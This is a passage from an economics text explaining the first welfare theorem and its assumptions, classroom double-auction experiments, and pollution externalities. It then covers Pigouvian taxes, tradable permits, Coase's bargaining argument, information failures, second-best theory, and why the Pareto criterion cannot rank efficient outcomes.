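The claim that a preferred bundle must be unaffordable depends on price-taking. If Ana knew that selling less bread would raise its price, she might hold some back and end up with a bundle that was not her favourite among those she could afford at the going price. The claim about profits also depends on price-taking, because a firm that limits its output to keep prices high is not choosing the most profitable plan at those prices.

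Everyone must also face the same prices, or there is no single price list for adding up the costs. Levin includes this among the model's "heroic implicit assumptions", along with price-taking and a market for every good.

The proof needs that last assumption because it measures bundles by their cost. If people care about something that has no price, such as quiet streets, a change could make someone better off without costing any more. *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Arrow and Debreu, 1954) counts the same good at two places or two dates as two goods, so a loaf for delivery in Leeds next March needs a price today.

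The proof also assumes there are no *externalities*, which are effects of one party's actions on another that prices don't reflect. If waste from a bakery kills Ben's fish, a change at the bakery could help him even if he buys the same things as before.

The claim that the other people's bundles cost at least their whole wealth assumes that people always want a little more of something. Quint points out that no other step uses this assumption. Suppose Ana is full once she has 5 loaves and 5 fish, and she and Ben each own 6 of each. At prices of 1, neither can do better by trading, so this is a competitive equilibrium. But it is not efficient, because Ana could give Ben a loaf at no loss to herself.

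The proof doesn't require people to have similar tastes or firms to face rising costs. Blaug lists economies of scale among the exceptions to the theorem, but they can rule out the competitive equilibrium that the theorem assumes. A firm whose cost per loaf keeps falling as it produces more may want to expand without limit at a fixed price, in which case no such equilibrium exists.

### When money can carry welfare from one person to another

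Pareto efficiency requires the largest possible surplus when utility is *transferable* through money, though not in general. Utility is transferable when an extra pound is worth the same to a given person however much they have, and people can make whatever payments they agree on. If the surplus could be larger, people could then move to the allocation with the largest surplus and share the gain through payments, leaving everyone better off. Because a competitive equilibrium is efficient, it must also have the largest surplus in this case.

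Suppose a concert ticket is worth £20 to Ben and £50 to Ana. Both would want it at £10, and neither would at £60. The market clears at prices between £20 and £50, and the ticket goes to Ana, who values it most.

*Optimal Transport in Economics* (Fahli and Galichon, 2026) proves the result for workers and firms that pair up and divide what they produce. Suppose two workers, Mia and Tom, can each work at a bakery or a fishery, and each employer has one job to fill. The table gives the value of what each worker-employer pair would produce.

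| | Bakery | Fishery |
|---|---|---|
| **Mia** | 10 | 8 |
| **Tom** | 7 | 3 |

Sending Mia to the fishery and Tom to the bakery produces 15. Mia and the bakery are the most productive pair, but putting them together leaves Tom at the fishery, for a total of 13. One way to divide the 15 is 5 for Mia, 3 for the fishery, 2 for Tom and 5 for the bakery. Nobody can then gain by switching. Mia and the bakery would produce 10 together, but they already receive 10. Tom and the fishery would produce 3, but they receive 5.

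These payoffs also show that 15 is the maximum. No worker and employer can produce more together than their combined payoffs, so any other pairing of everyone produces at most the sum of all four payoffs, which is 15. Fahli and Galichon describe the planner's best assignment and the one that decentralised bargaining reaches as the same outcome.

The extra assumption rarely holds exactly, but it is plausible when the sums are small compared with people's incomes, as with a concert ticket.

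### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem applies no matter who owns the goods at the start. Even the allocation in which Ana owns everything is a competitive equilibrium, with prices of 1 and no trade.

It also assumes that an equilibrium exists, which isn't always true. In an example from Quint, two people each start with one unit of two goods. The first values the goods only in equal amounts, like left and right shoes, so she won't trade at any positive prices. The second cares only about whichever good he has more of, so he wants to swap all of one for the other. No positive prices can satisfy both, and if either good were free, the second person would want an unlimited amount of it.

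Arrow and Debreu proved that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions. Their first result assumes, among other things, that production has no economies of scale, that people prefer mixtures of goods to extremes, and that everyone could live on what they own and still have some of every good left to sell. They called this last assumption "clearly unrealistic", and in a second result they replaced it with the condition that everyone can supply some useful kind of labour. The first result therefore excludes anyone too poor to survive without trading, whereas the efficiency theorem does not.

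An economy can also have several equilibria, and Levin gives an example with three. All three are efficient, so moving from one to another generally helps one trader at the other's expense. The theorem gives no reason to expect any one equilibrium over the others.

The theorem also does not explain how an economy reaches equilibrium. Arrow and Debreu set this question aside because answering it would require a theory of how prices change while markets are out of equilibrium. It is also unclear who changes prices if everyone takes them as given.

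### How close real trading comes

Experiments give some evidence on whether traders find an equilibrium. Vernon Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, ran a series of markets with students, beginning in 1955. Each buyer received a card with the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller received a card with the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. Traders called out bids and offers that anyone in the room could accept. A buyer and seller who made a deal dropped out until the next trading period, when the market reopened with the same cards. Economists call this a *double auction* because both buyers and sellers propose prices.

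Only Smith could work out the equilibrium from the cards. His first test had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with limits ranging from $0.75 to $3.25. Theory predicted six trades at $2.00. The average price was $1.80 in the first period and $2.03 in the fifth, when six trades took place. The table compares this test with five others.

| Feature of the market | Predicted price | Average price, first period | Average price, last period |
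|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers and sellers evenly matched | $2.00 | $1.80 | $2.03 |
| Graduate students of economic theory | $3.125 | $3.12 | $3.12 |
| Every seller would accept $4.00 or less | $10.75 | $5.29 | $10.90 |
| Sellers had much more to gain than buyers | $3.40 | $2.12 | $3.34 |
| Every seller had the same minimum, $3.10 | $3.10 | $3.53 | $3.32 |
| Only sellers could call out prices | $2.25 | $2.50 | $2.12 |

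Prices came close to equilibrium in four of these tests, including one where trading began at about half the predicted price. In the test where every seller had the same minimum price, the equilibrium price would have given sellers no profit, so they held out for more. Smith later repeated this test with real money, paying traders their profits plus a small sum for each trade. By the third period, every trade took place at $3.10. When only sellers could call out prices, buyers overpaid at first but then refused high offers, after which prices stayed below equilibrium. Smith cautiously concluded that even small groups tend strongly towards equilibrium if they cannot collude and if every bid, offer and deal is public.

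*Competitive Market Behavior* (Ikica, Jantschgi and colleagues, 2023) reports on a much larger sample of 104 double auctions with more than 1,700 people. Prices converged after a few trading periods. Early prices tended to be below equilibrium, which favoured buyers.

Economics instructors have also run thousands of rounds of double auctions on MobLab, an online teaching platform where traders see one another's bids and offers. In rounds played by students in North America, Europe and Asia between 2013 and 2017, the first price averaged 15.3 per cent above equilibrium and the final price 1.7 per cent above it. Final prices differed little between countries. Whether early prices are too high or too low therefore seems to depend on the details of the market, but in both sets of experiments the error shrank with trading.

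However, the theorem is about who ends up with the goods, and prices can look right even when the allocation is inefficient. Traders in these markets care about money profits, so economists measure efficiency as the traders' total surplus divided by the largest surplus possible. The MobLab students achieved 81.5 per cent on average, rising to about 92 per cent by the seventh period. Roughly half of the lost surplus came from profitable trades that nobody made, and the rest came from trades by people who would have stayed out of the market in equilibrium.

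Those extra trades can benefit both parties and still lead to an inefficient allocation. Suppose a buyer who values the good at £40 pays £35 to a seller whose minimum is £30. Elsewhere in the room, a buyer who values it at £20 pays £15 to a seller whose minimum is £10. Everyone has gained £5, but one unit now belongs to someone who values it at £20, and the seller whose minimum was £30 would gladly buy it for £25. If everyone had been able to see all the prices, the £40 buyer would have found the cheaper seller.

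Mistakes like this are common when traders haggle in pairs. *A classroom market experiment* covers 243 markets in which first-year students made private deals around a room, and the instructor displayed the prices only after trading ended. The average price was within £4 of equilibrium in about 70 per cent of the markets, but matched it, after rounding, in only about 5 per cent. About 60 per cent had more trades than in equilibrium and so lost some of the surplus. Many pairs split the difference between their limits. Even so, when the instructor changed supply or demand, the average price moved in the predicted direction about 90 per cent of the time.

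The number of traders seems to matter less than the rules. In *Competition with indivisibilities and few traders*, Martinelli, Wang and Zheng (2022) model a similar market in which traders know that they can influence prices. Suppose that trade takes place and each trader responds as well as possible to the others. The outcome is then always competitive if at least two buyers and two sellers are willing to trade at every competitive price. Otherwise, some outcomes are not competitive. Traders don't need to be especially clever either. Price changes in the MobLab auctions closely resembled those produced by simulated traders who bid at random but never at a loss, although random bidding cannot explain why the students improved from one period to the next.

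These results are good evidence that a well-organised market for a single good can come close to equilibrium, but much weaker evidence about whole economies. The experimenters gave people fixed values for a good that nobody could resell, and usually kept supply and demand the same from period to period, whereas the theorem requires all markets to clear together, including those for goods that people will use years from now. The traders in Smith's auctions also set prices themselves by outbidding and undercutting one another, so the experiments support the theorem's conclusion without showing that people take prices as given, as it assumes.

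### From Pareto to Arrow and Debreu

Pareto stated the theorem in 1906 and supported it with a diagram and a long mathematical appendix. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell thought the result almost self-evident, because if a further exchange could benefit everyone involved, they would already have made it. His argument assumes that people can find every beneficial exchange, but the students haggling in pairs often missed such exchanges.

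In the 1930s and 1940s, economists including Abba Lerner and Oskar Lange restated the result, using calculus to show that equilibrium makes everyone's rates of exchange equal. That condition can fail when someone holds none of a good, as when Ana wants only bread and Ben wants only fish. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, working separately, replaced the calculus argument with the argument from costs, which also covers such cases. According to Blaug, Arrow seems to have been the first to number the "optimality theorems", in 1963. The second theorem, a partial converse of the first, describes when an efficient allocation can be an equilibrium if people start with suitable endowments.

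### Adam Smith's invisible hand

Textbooks often trace the theorem to the passage in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) where Adam Smith wrote that an "invisible hand" leads people who pursue their own gain to benefit society. Levin's notes, for example, describe the theorem as formal support for Smith's claim. Blaug, however, calls the idea that Smith stated an early version of the theorem "a historical travesty".

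Blaug points out that the phrase "invisible hand" appears only once in *The Wealth of Nations*, in a discussion of why merchants prefer to invest at home, and that Smith never used it to describe the price system. He also argues that by competition Smith meant rivalry, in which sellers undercut one another, buyers outbid one another, and new firms enter a trade. The price-taking firm came later, in the work of the French economist Augustin Cournot in 1838. Such a firm never cuts its price to win a customer, because it can already sell as much as it wants at the market price.

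Blaug seems right about this, although in both ideas people who aim only at their own benefit bring about a result that nobody intended. The traders who shouted bids in Vernon Smith's experiments were competing in Adam Smith's sense, so the best evidence that markets reach equilibrium comes from the kind of competition that the theorem leaves out.

The two ideas also differ in what counts as a good result. Adam Smith admired commercial society because its growth raised the living standards of even its poorest members. The theorem is about making the best use of existing goods and technology. These aims can conflict. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, which is inefficient while it lasts, but governments accept this because patents encourage inventors to disclose and spread new knowledge. The economist Joseph Schumpeter defended big business on similar grounds, arguing that an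 economy that is efficient at every moment may do worse in the long run than one that never is.

The farm that turns fish into bread shows that the theorem does not guarantee that everyone gains from growth. Before the farm opens, Ana and Ben trade from endowments of (10, 2) and (2, 10) to equal shares, and each scores 36. Afterwards a loaf is worth half a fish, so Ana's endowment is worth 7 fish and Ben's is worth 11. Ana ends up with 7 loaves and 3.5 fish and scores 24.5, which is worse than before, while Ben ends up with 11 loaves and 5.5 fish and scores 60.5. Each equilibrium is efficient given the technology available at the time. With the farm, the economy could give each of them 9 loaves and 4.5 fish, for a score of 40.5, which both would prefer to what they had before it opened, but the market does not reach that allocation from these endowments.

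## How pollution and other market imperfections make output inefficient

The first welfare theorem can fail when people affect one another in ways that prices don't cover. For example, a factory pays for its coal and labour but usually not for the harm its smoke does to its neighbours. Its owner has no financial reason to count that harm when deciding how much to produce, and so tends to produce too much.

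### Ten units too many

Suppose several competing firms in one town make the same good, and let *Q* be the total number of units they make. One more unit is worth 100 − *Q* pounds to a buyer (its *marginal value*) and costs a firm 20 + *Q* pounds to make (its *marginal cost*). Each unit also creates smoke that does £20 of damage, meaning that nearby residents would together pay up to £20 to avoid it.

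Firms expand until one more unit is worth no more to a buyer than it costs to make:

100 − *Q* = 20 + *Q*

They therefore make 40 units and sell them at £60 each. The efficient output also takes the smoke into account:

100 − *Q* = 20 + *Q* + 20

This gives 30 units. The ten extra units are worth £650 to buyers, because their marginal value falls steadily from £70 to £60 and averages £65. They cost firms £550 to make and do £200 of damage to residents. The total cost to society is therefore £750, which exceeds their value by £100.

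A Pareto improvement is therefore available. Cutting output to 30 would save residents £200 and cost buyers and firms £100 between them, so a payment of £150 from the residents could leave everyone better off, depending on who gets the money. The cut raises the price to £70, so firms gain £250 and buyers lose £350. Buyers need at least £350 to be no worse off, which is more than the firms gain, so residents must contribute too. A law that limited output to 30 without compensating buyers would be efficient, but it would not be a Pareto improvement.

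These calculations assume, like the concert-ticket example, that the value of money doesn't vary with income. Without that assumption, the efficient output can depend on who is rich. Poor residents might be able to offer only £10 to prevent the smoke from one unit, but demand at least £30 to put up with it if they had the right to stop it. The efficient output would be 35 units if the damage were valued at £10 per unit, and 25 if it were valued at £30.

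### A tax on smoke or a limit on it

Pigou analysed cases like this in *The Economics of Welfare*. Coase reports in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that most economists who followed Pigou's approach wanted the government to make factory owners pay for the damage, tax their smoke, or keep factories out of residential districts.

A *Pigouvian tax* equals the damage done by one more unit. Here the tax is £20 per unit, which raises the firms' marginal cost to 40 + *Q*. They then make 30 units and sell them at £70 each, keeping £50 after tax. The tax raises £600, and output is efficient whoever receives that money.

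If firms can produce more cleanly, the government should tax the smoke and not the goods. Suppose a filter costs £12 per unit of output and removes all the smoke. Firms that would otherwise pay £20 in smoke tax per unit will fit the filter. Their marginal cost becomes 32 + *Q*, so they make 34 units and do no damage. A tax on each unit of output would give them no reason to buy the filter.

The government could instead issue 30 permits, each allowing a firm to make one unit, and let firms trade them. At that output, buyers will pay £70 for a unit that costs £50 to make, so a permit sells for £20. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, point out that trading gives pollution a single price. A firm that can reduce its pollution for less than that price will do so and sell its spare permits to firms with higher costs.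 The European Union uses a system like this for greenhouse gases from large industrial installations, with a cap that falls over time.

The two policies lead to different output when the government misjudges the industry's costs. Suppose marginal cost is actually 30 + *Q*, which makes 25 units efficient. A tax of £20 still leads firms to make 25 units. With 30 permits, they make 30 units and the permit price falls to £10. The tax works better here because every unit does the same damage. If the smoke were harmless up to 30 units and deadly beyond that, a fixed number of permits would be safer.

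### Coase's bargain

Ronald Coase objected that economists had been asking how to restrain the polluter, even though restraint also does harm. He gave the example of a confectioner whose noisy machinery disturbed a doctor next door. Stopping the machinery would help the doctor and hurt the confectioner, so the problem is to avoid the more serious harm.

He then considered what people would do if bargaining cost nothing. In his main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm. The first steer destroys $1 worth of crops a year, the second another $2 and the third another $3. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, keeping a third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to get rid of that steer, and the rancher gives up this money if he keeps the animal. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3 after his other costs.

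The same reasoning applies to the factory town. If firms may pollute, residents will pay up to £200 in total for a cut to 30 units, and firms and buyers together will accept anything above £100. If residents may forbid production, firms and buyers must pay them instead. Making 30 units is worth £1,500 to firms and buyers and does £600 of damage, so the two sides can agree on a payment between those amounts. They won't agree on 40 units, because the last ten would bring firms and buyers only £100 more and do £200 more damage. Output is 30 units in both cases, but residents are much better off if they have the right to forbid production.

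Coase also showed that making polluters compensate their victims can be wasteful. Suppose a farmer spends $10 growing a crop worth $12, and cattle destroy $3 worth of it. If the rancher pays for the damage, the farmer still makes $2 and keeps planting, even though only $9 worth of the crop survives. Both would gain if the rancher paid the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the land unplanted. Similarly, residents who are fully compensated for smoke have no reason to move away or seal their windows, even when that would be the cheapest solution.

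Economists later called the claim about costless bargaining the *Coase theorem*. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, argues that Coase did not intend to offer a theorem or regard this claim as his main insight. According to Medema, Coase used the negotiated solutions as a "convenient fiction" to expose what he saw as an equally fictional approach in Pigou's tradition. Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic" and devoted much of the article to what happens when it does not hold.

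### Why a whole town can't bargain

To make a deal, people have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Coase thought the cost of these steps would often prevent a deal over smoke, which may affect a vast number of people. If the town has 1,000 residents, each gains an average of only 20 pence from the cut to 30 units, which is hardly enough to justify attending a meeting.

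Each resident would also do better by letting the others pay. *The Organization of Economic Activity* (Arrow 1969) uses pollution as its key example of a seller being unable to exclude people who don't pay, because nobody can supply clean air to one resident without supplying the neighbours. If every resident instead had the right to forbid production, each could demand most of the gain in return for agreeing. Arrow describes the same problem when a developer needs many small plots of land, and notes that governments use compulsory purchase to avoid it.

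Arrow treats an externality as a missing market. If the smoke reaching each resident were a separate good with its own price, the first welfare theorem would apply again. But if everyone's consumption of every good can affect everyone else, an economy with *n* people and *m* goods would need *n*²*m* of these personal goods, or ten million for 1,000 people and ten goods. Each would have one buyer and one seller, so neither would have much reason to take its price as given.

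Even a few people may fail to agree on how to share a gain. Arrow cites bargaining theories in which two people reach the best joint outcome and split the gain equally. In the factory town, residents would then pay £150 and each side would gain £50. Adding a third party can make every division unstable. In Arrow's example, one person working alone produces 1 unit, two together produce 4, and three produce 5. It is efficient for all three to work together, but any pair can leave and share 4, so each pair must receive at least 4 to stay. That requires a total of at least 6, but only 5 is available. Arrow therefore doubted that bargaining costs are the only obstacle to efficiency.

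Unpriced effects do not always cause inefficiency, however. Li, Zenou and Zhou (2026), in *When Do Markets Work?*, study economies in which people trade fixed quantities of goods and care about one another's consumption. In one two-person example, the market outcome is inefficient when only the first person benefits from the other's consumption of a good. Both would gain if the first person gave the second some of that good in exchange for some of the other good. When each benefits equally from the other's consumption, the market outcome is efficient, because the externality distorts both people's choices in the same way. This result does not apply to the factory town, where the problem is how much to produce and the harm runs only one way.

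Li and colleagues also show that giving each person their own prices for these effects can restore efficiency. Some people may still be worse off, because they had been getting large benefits without paying for them.

### How much damage air pollution does

A government needs an estimate of the damage from pollution to set a Pigouvian tax. Muller and colleagues estimated this damage for American industries using emissions from 2002. They used a computer model of how pollution spreads and affects health, crops and other things people value. In the model, they added one ton of a pollutant at one source, recalculated the damage across the country, and repeated this for about 10,000 sources and six pollutants. They then multiplied the damage per ton by each source's emissions to get its total damage.

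They compared each industry's damage with its *value added*, the value of what it sells minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. Damage totaled $184 billion a year, about a third of it from utilities.

| Industry | Damage, $ billion | Damage divided by value added |
|---|---|---|
| Burning solid waste | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Sewage treatment | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Coal-fired power | 53.4 | 2.2 |
| Livestock | 14.8 | 0.6 |
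| Crops | 15.3 | 0.3 |
| Trucking | 9.2 | 0.1 |

Damage exceeded value added in seven industries. Muller and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the country would be better off without them. If these industries had to pay for their pollution, they would charge more and pollute less. Sewage treatment may also be worth more to the public than the fees it charges. The ratio of damage to value added is also a poor guide to inefficiency, which depends on the harm from the last unit produced. In the factory town, firms sell £2,400 worth of goods and do only £800 of damage, yet producing ten of their 40 units is inefficient.

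Comparing the damage from one more ton of pollution with the cost of preventing it gives better evidence of inefficiency. American coal plants traded permits for sulphur dioxide, so the permit price showed the cost of cutting another ton. At most plants, that ton did damage worth more than the permit price. The government had issued too many permits, and Muller and colleagues estimated that an efficient limit would reduce damage by roughly $30 billion a year.

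Early deaths made up 94 per cent of the damage from coal plants, so the figures depend heavily on the value placed on avoiding a death. Economists estimate this from people's *willingness to pay*, the most money they would give up to obtain a change. If each of 10,000 people would pay $200 to reduce their risk of dying by one in 10,000, together they would pay $2 million to avoid one death on average. Using $2 million where Muller and colleagues used $6 million cuts the ratio for coal power from 2.2 to 0.8. Their main estimate also gives less weight to the deaths of older people, who have fewer years left to live. Cropper and Park report in *Incorporating Air and Water Pollution into the National Income and Product Accounts* that valuing all deaths equally raises the total from 1.8 to 4.4 per cent of GDP. Neither change much affects which industries rank as most harmful, so the ranking is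 more reliable than the totals.

Air pollution damage in the United States fell from roughly 30 per cent of output after the Second World War to under 10 per cent in 2016, according to *Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the U.S. Economy*. Cropper and Park cite estimates that damage from electric utilities fell from $245 billion in 2010 to $133 billion in 2017. In the EU, pollution from large industrial sites did damage equal to 2 per cent of GDP in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Costs to EU of air pollution from large industrial installations remain considerable*. The European Environment Agency estimates that energy-intensive industries such as steel, cement and chemicals caused over €73 billion of damage that year, 58 per cent of it from carbon dioxide.

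The most recent American estimate is for data centres, whose harm comes mainly from the power stations that supply them. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) puts the damage for 2025 at about $25 billion, or 5 per cent of the industry's GDP. The proportion varies widely between states, and in North Dakota the damage is more than five times the industry's GDP there. Greenhouse gases account for about 80 per cent of the total, so the result depends on the harm attributed to each ton of carbon dioxide. Lowering that value from about $190 to $50 reduces the total to $9.9 billion.

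Governments don't always use such estimates. Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency has stopped assigning a dollar value to the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency says it won't resume doing so until it has enough confidence in the modelling. But when an analysis leaves out a benefit because its size is uncertain, it effectively values that benefit at zero.

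### Market power and public goods

Markets can also produce too little. Suppose the factories make no smoke but one company owns them all. To sell another unit, the company has to lower its price on every unit, so the extra revenue is only 100 − 2*Q*. It stops when extra revenue equals its marginal cost of 20 + *Q*, at about 26.7 units and a price of £73.33. The efficient output without smoke is 40. Buyers would pay more for the missing units than they cost to make, so the company and its customers could both gain from trading them.

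If bargaining were costless, a monopolist's customers could band together and offer it a better deal. Arrow explains that this rarely happens because a few producers can negotiate with one another cheaply, while thousands of consumers can't. A monopoly may also be hard to avoid when production has large economies of scale. If average cost keeps falling as a firm grows, an additional unit costs less than the average, so a firm that charged only this marginal cost would lose money.

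A *public good* is one that a person can enjoy without leaving less for others, such as a flood barrier. It is usually also hard to exclude people who don't pay. Suppose a barrier would cost £20,000 and be worth £30 to each of 1,000 households. Building it and charging each household £20 would be a Pareto improvement, but no household would build it alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Building the barrier is efficient if all the households' valuations add up to more than its cost, whereas producing a loaf of bread is efficient if one person values it at more than its cost.

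Being able to exclude people who don't pay doesn't solve the problem by itself. Arrow imagines a lighthouse that only one ship can see at a time, so the keeper can switch off the light when a ship hasn't paid. Each use then has one buyer and one seller, with no competition to set the price. If haggling is expensive, providing the light free may be most efficient. Patents are inefficient for a similar reason, because using an idea doesn't use it up, and charging for it excludes people who could benefit without making anyone else worse off.

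### When people don't know enough

An insurer often knows less about its customers' risks than they do. Suppose half of them expect to claim £100 a year and half expect to claim £300, but the insurer can't tell them apart. If it charges everyone £200, the low-risk customers buy less insurance than the high-risk ones. Claims then average more than £200 per policy, and the insurer has to raise the price. As Arrow explains, the result is inefficient because low-risk customers miss out on insurance they would buy at a price matching their own risk.

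A government can't see customers' risks either, so a fairer test of market failure is whether a government with the same limits could do better. If it couldn't make anyone better off without harming someone else, the economy is *constrained Pareto efficient*.

Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that market economies generally fail even this test. Stiglitz (2017) states their result broadly in *The Revolution of Information Economics*, saying that whenever people have imperfect and unequal information, or cannot insure against every risk, some feasible intervention could make some people better off and nobody worse off. He adds that these conditions hold "essentially always". In a footnote to *The Private Uses of Public Interests*, Stiglitz (1998) explains that the result allows for the cost of gathering information and setting up new markets.

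Stiglitz illustrates the mechanism with smokers who buy health insurance from companies that cannot see who smokes. Each smoker's illnesses raise everybody's premiums, but the smoker pays only a tiny part of the increase. Suppose 100 similar people share an insurer, and the last packet of cigarettes each of them smokes in a year adds £5 to expected medical bills. Each packet raises its own smoker's premium by only 5 pence, so people smoke it if it is worth at least 5 pence more to them than its price. If all 100 gave up that packet, each would lose a pleasure worth about 5 pence more than the packet's price and save £5 in premiums. A small tax on cigarettes could bring this about if the government returned the revenue equally, without the government needing to know who smokes.

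In the bread-and-fish economy, a higher price for bread hurts buyers exactly as much as it helps sellers, so one person's effect on prices creates no inefficiency. Higher insurance premiums, by contrast, reflect a real increase in illness that the smoker had little reason to prevent. Insurers respond by limiting cover, which gives customers more reason to look after themselves but leaves them exposed to risks they would have paid to avoid.

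The theorem shows that a beneficial intervention exists, but a government still has to find it. The cigarette tax makes everyone better off because the 100 people are alike. If some smoke much more than others, the heaviest smokers may pay more in tax than they save, and the government would have to compensate them but could not identify them. Stiglitz acknowledges that these failures are harder to correct than pollution because they are spread throughout the economy, whereas a government can in principle measure a factory's emissions and charge for them.

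### What governments get wrong

A government that finds a Pareto improvement may still be unable to carry it out. Stiglitz learned this as a member of President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers. Publicly owned dams sold electricity far below its market price, but there was often too little money to expand them. Under one proposal, private firms would bid for the right to upgrade the dams and sell the extra electricity at market prices. Existing customers would keep their current supply at the old price, so nobody seemed to lose.

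The customers who benefited from cheap electricity did not want to take the risk. Some may have hoped to get the extra electricity cheaply themselves. The plan would also have drawn attention to their subsidy, and no government can guarantee that its successors will keep a promise to continue it. Once people considered what might happen next, the proposal was no longer clearly a Pareto improvement.

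Coase warned that officials are fallible, face political pressure and have no competitors to keep them in check, and that general rules also apply to cases they do not suit. He argued that it is sometimes best to do nothing about a harmful effect, because any remedy would cost more than the harm. But he thought regulation was particularly likely to help with smoke, since so many people are involved that private bargaining is expensive.

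Stiglitz sees a tension between two claims made by some critics of government, that private bargaining solves externalities and that politics is full of waste. If bargaining worked well, politicians and interest groups would also bargain their way to efficient policies. Governments, though, face the same information problems that undermine markets. Greenwald and Stiglitz's theorem removes the presumption that markets can't be improved on, but a particular intervention still needs evidence that officials can identify, adopt and keep to it.

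### When fixing one problem makes things worse

Governments can seldom remove every imperfection at once, and in 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that removing just one may not be an improvement. Efficiency requires many conditions to hold, such as every price equalling marginal cost. If one condition cannot be met, meeting the others is generally no longer best. Economists call this the theory of the *second best*.

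Suppose the company that owns all the factories does produce smoke, and each unit of output causes the same £20 of damage. The efficient output is again 30. If the company makes *Q* units instead, the loss, including smoke damage, is (30 − *Q*)² pounds.

| Policy | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the monopoly alone | 26.7 | £11 |
| Tax the smoke at £20 per unit | 20 | £100 |
| Break up the monopoly | 40 | £100 |
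| Tax the smoke and break up the monopoly | 30 | £0 |

The company produces too little because it is a monopoly and too much because it pollutes, so the two faults largely cancel. Correcting only one of them raises the loss from £11 to £100. If the government cannot break up the monopoly, its best policy is to pay the company a subsidy of £10 per unit, even though it pollutes. At the efficient output of 30 units, one more unit would add £40 to the company's revenue and £50 to its costs, and the subsidy covers the difference.

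The theorem doesn't imply that partial reforms usually do harm. If the damage were £60 per unit, the efficient output would be 10, and a £20 tax would move the monopoly closer to it. In Lipsey and Lancaster's mathematics, the condition that cannot be met becomes an extra constraint, which changes the best policy in other markets only if those markets affect the constraint. A monopoly in steel may be a reason to leave smoke from steelworks untaxed, but a monopoly in salt is not if changes in steel production have no effect on the salt market.

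## Why the criterion cannot choose between efficient outcomes

A government that makes an economy efficient still has to decide who gets the benefit. In the factory town with many competing firms, taxing each unit £20 or issuing 30 tradable permits reduces output to the efficient 30 units. Either policy also creates £600 in tax revenue or permit value for the government to distribute.

Excluding the £600, buyers still lose £350 and residents still gain £200 compared with the unregulated market. Firms now lose £350 too, because they keep only £50 per unit instead of £60. The table shows how much each group gains or loses overall under three different ways of adding the £600.

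| Plan | Who gets the £600 | Buyers | Firms | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' dividend | Residents | −£350 | −£350 | +£800 |
| Free permits | Firms, in the form of permits | −£350 | +£250 | +£200 |
| Shared gain | Buyers and firms equally, with £150 more from residents | +£25 | +£25 | +£50 |

Every row adds up to £100, the amount the ten extra units had been costing the town. The payments must be fixed sums, because a refund of £20 on each unit would cancel the tax and bring back the extra output.

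All three plans are efficient, on the earlier assumption that the value of money doesn't vary with income. Only the shared gain is a Pareto improvement on the unregulated market, but it doesn't rank above the other two plans, because residents would lose £750 if the town switched to it from the residents' dividend, and firms would lose £225 if the town switched to it from free permits.

### Every move has a loser

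The same thing happens with any two efficient allocations, and the argument is short:

1. The Pareto criterion ranks one allocation above another only if someone is better off in it and no one is worse off.
2. Suppose two allocations are both efficient and someone prefers the second. Then someone else must prefer the first. Otherwise the second would be a Pareto improvement on the first, which would not be efficient after all.
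3. The criterion therefore ranks neither above the other.

The argument's first step is a definition and its second follows logically, so there is little to dispute. It holds no matter how much more one side has at stake, so the criterion could not approve taking food from well-fed people to feed the starving.

*Social Welfare Orderings*, a textbook chapter, calls this incompleteness the most serious drawback of ranking allocations by the Pareto principle alone. It does not fault the principle itself, since someone can accept that a change is good when everyone gains and add other principles for cases where interests conflict. Sen says the criterion takes "no interest whatever in distributional issues", because addressing those issues requires considering such conflicts.

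Governments rarely choose between two fully efficient allocations, since no real economy is efficient in every respect. But the Pareto criterion can also fail to rank an efficient allocation against an inefficient one, as with the residents' dividend and the unregulated market. It cannot rank two policies whenever some people prefer one and others prefer the other, whether or not either policy is efficient.

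Two outcomes become very likely to be incomparable as the number of people grows. If each person were equally likely to gain or lose from a change, independently of everyone else, three people would all gain or all lose one time in four. For twenty people, this would happen about once in 500,000 times. Real interests overlap much more than this, and everyone may gain from clean drinking water. But a national policy affects millions of people, and two outcomes are incomparable if even one person gains and another loses.

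### What happens if unranked means equal

Treating outcomes that the criterion can't rank as equally good leads to contradictions, as the prisoner's dilemma has already shown. In 1969 Sen examined a rule that treats them this way despite the contradictions, now known as the *Pareto-extension rule*. *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (Weymark 1984) gives a version in which one outcome counts as at least as good as another unless the other is a Pareto improvement on it, so every Pareto-incomparable pair is a tie.

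Suppose the town starts with the shared gain. Under the rule, the residents' dividend is equally good, so the town switches to it. The unregulated market is as good as the residents' dividend under the rule, so the town then abolishes the tax. Neither step counts as a change for the worse, yet buyers and firms are now £25 worse off than at the start and residents are £50 worse off.

A small bonus doesn't break these ties, so they are not ties in the ordinary sense. If free permits and the shared gain were equally good, giving everyone an extra £1 under free permits should make that plan the better one. But buyers would still lose £349 under it and gain £25 under the shared gain, so the two plans would still count as equal under the rule.

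If the rule that calls incomparable outcomes equal ranks one outcome strictly above a second, and the second strictly above a third, it also ranks the first above the third, so strict improvements never form a cycle. Its ties do not carry over in this way. The alternative, which Weymark calls the strong Pareto rule, leaves incomparable pairs unranked, and its ties do carry over. Weymark proves that the two rules otherwise satisfy the same conditions. Both work for any preferences people might have, treat everyone alike, rank every Pareto improvement higher, and compare two outcomes using only people's preferences between those two. Under both rules, the efficient outcomes are the ones that no other outcome beats, so calling them equal does not help anyone choose among them.

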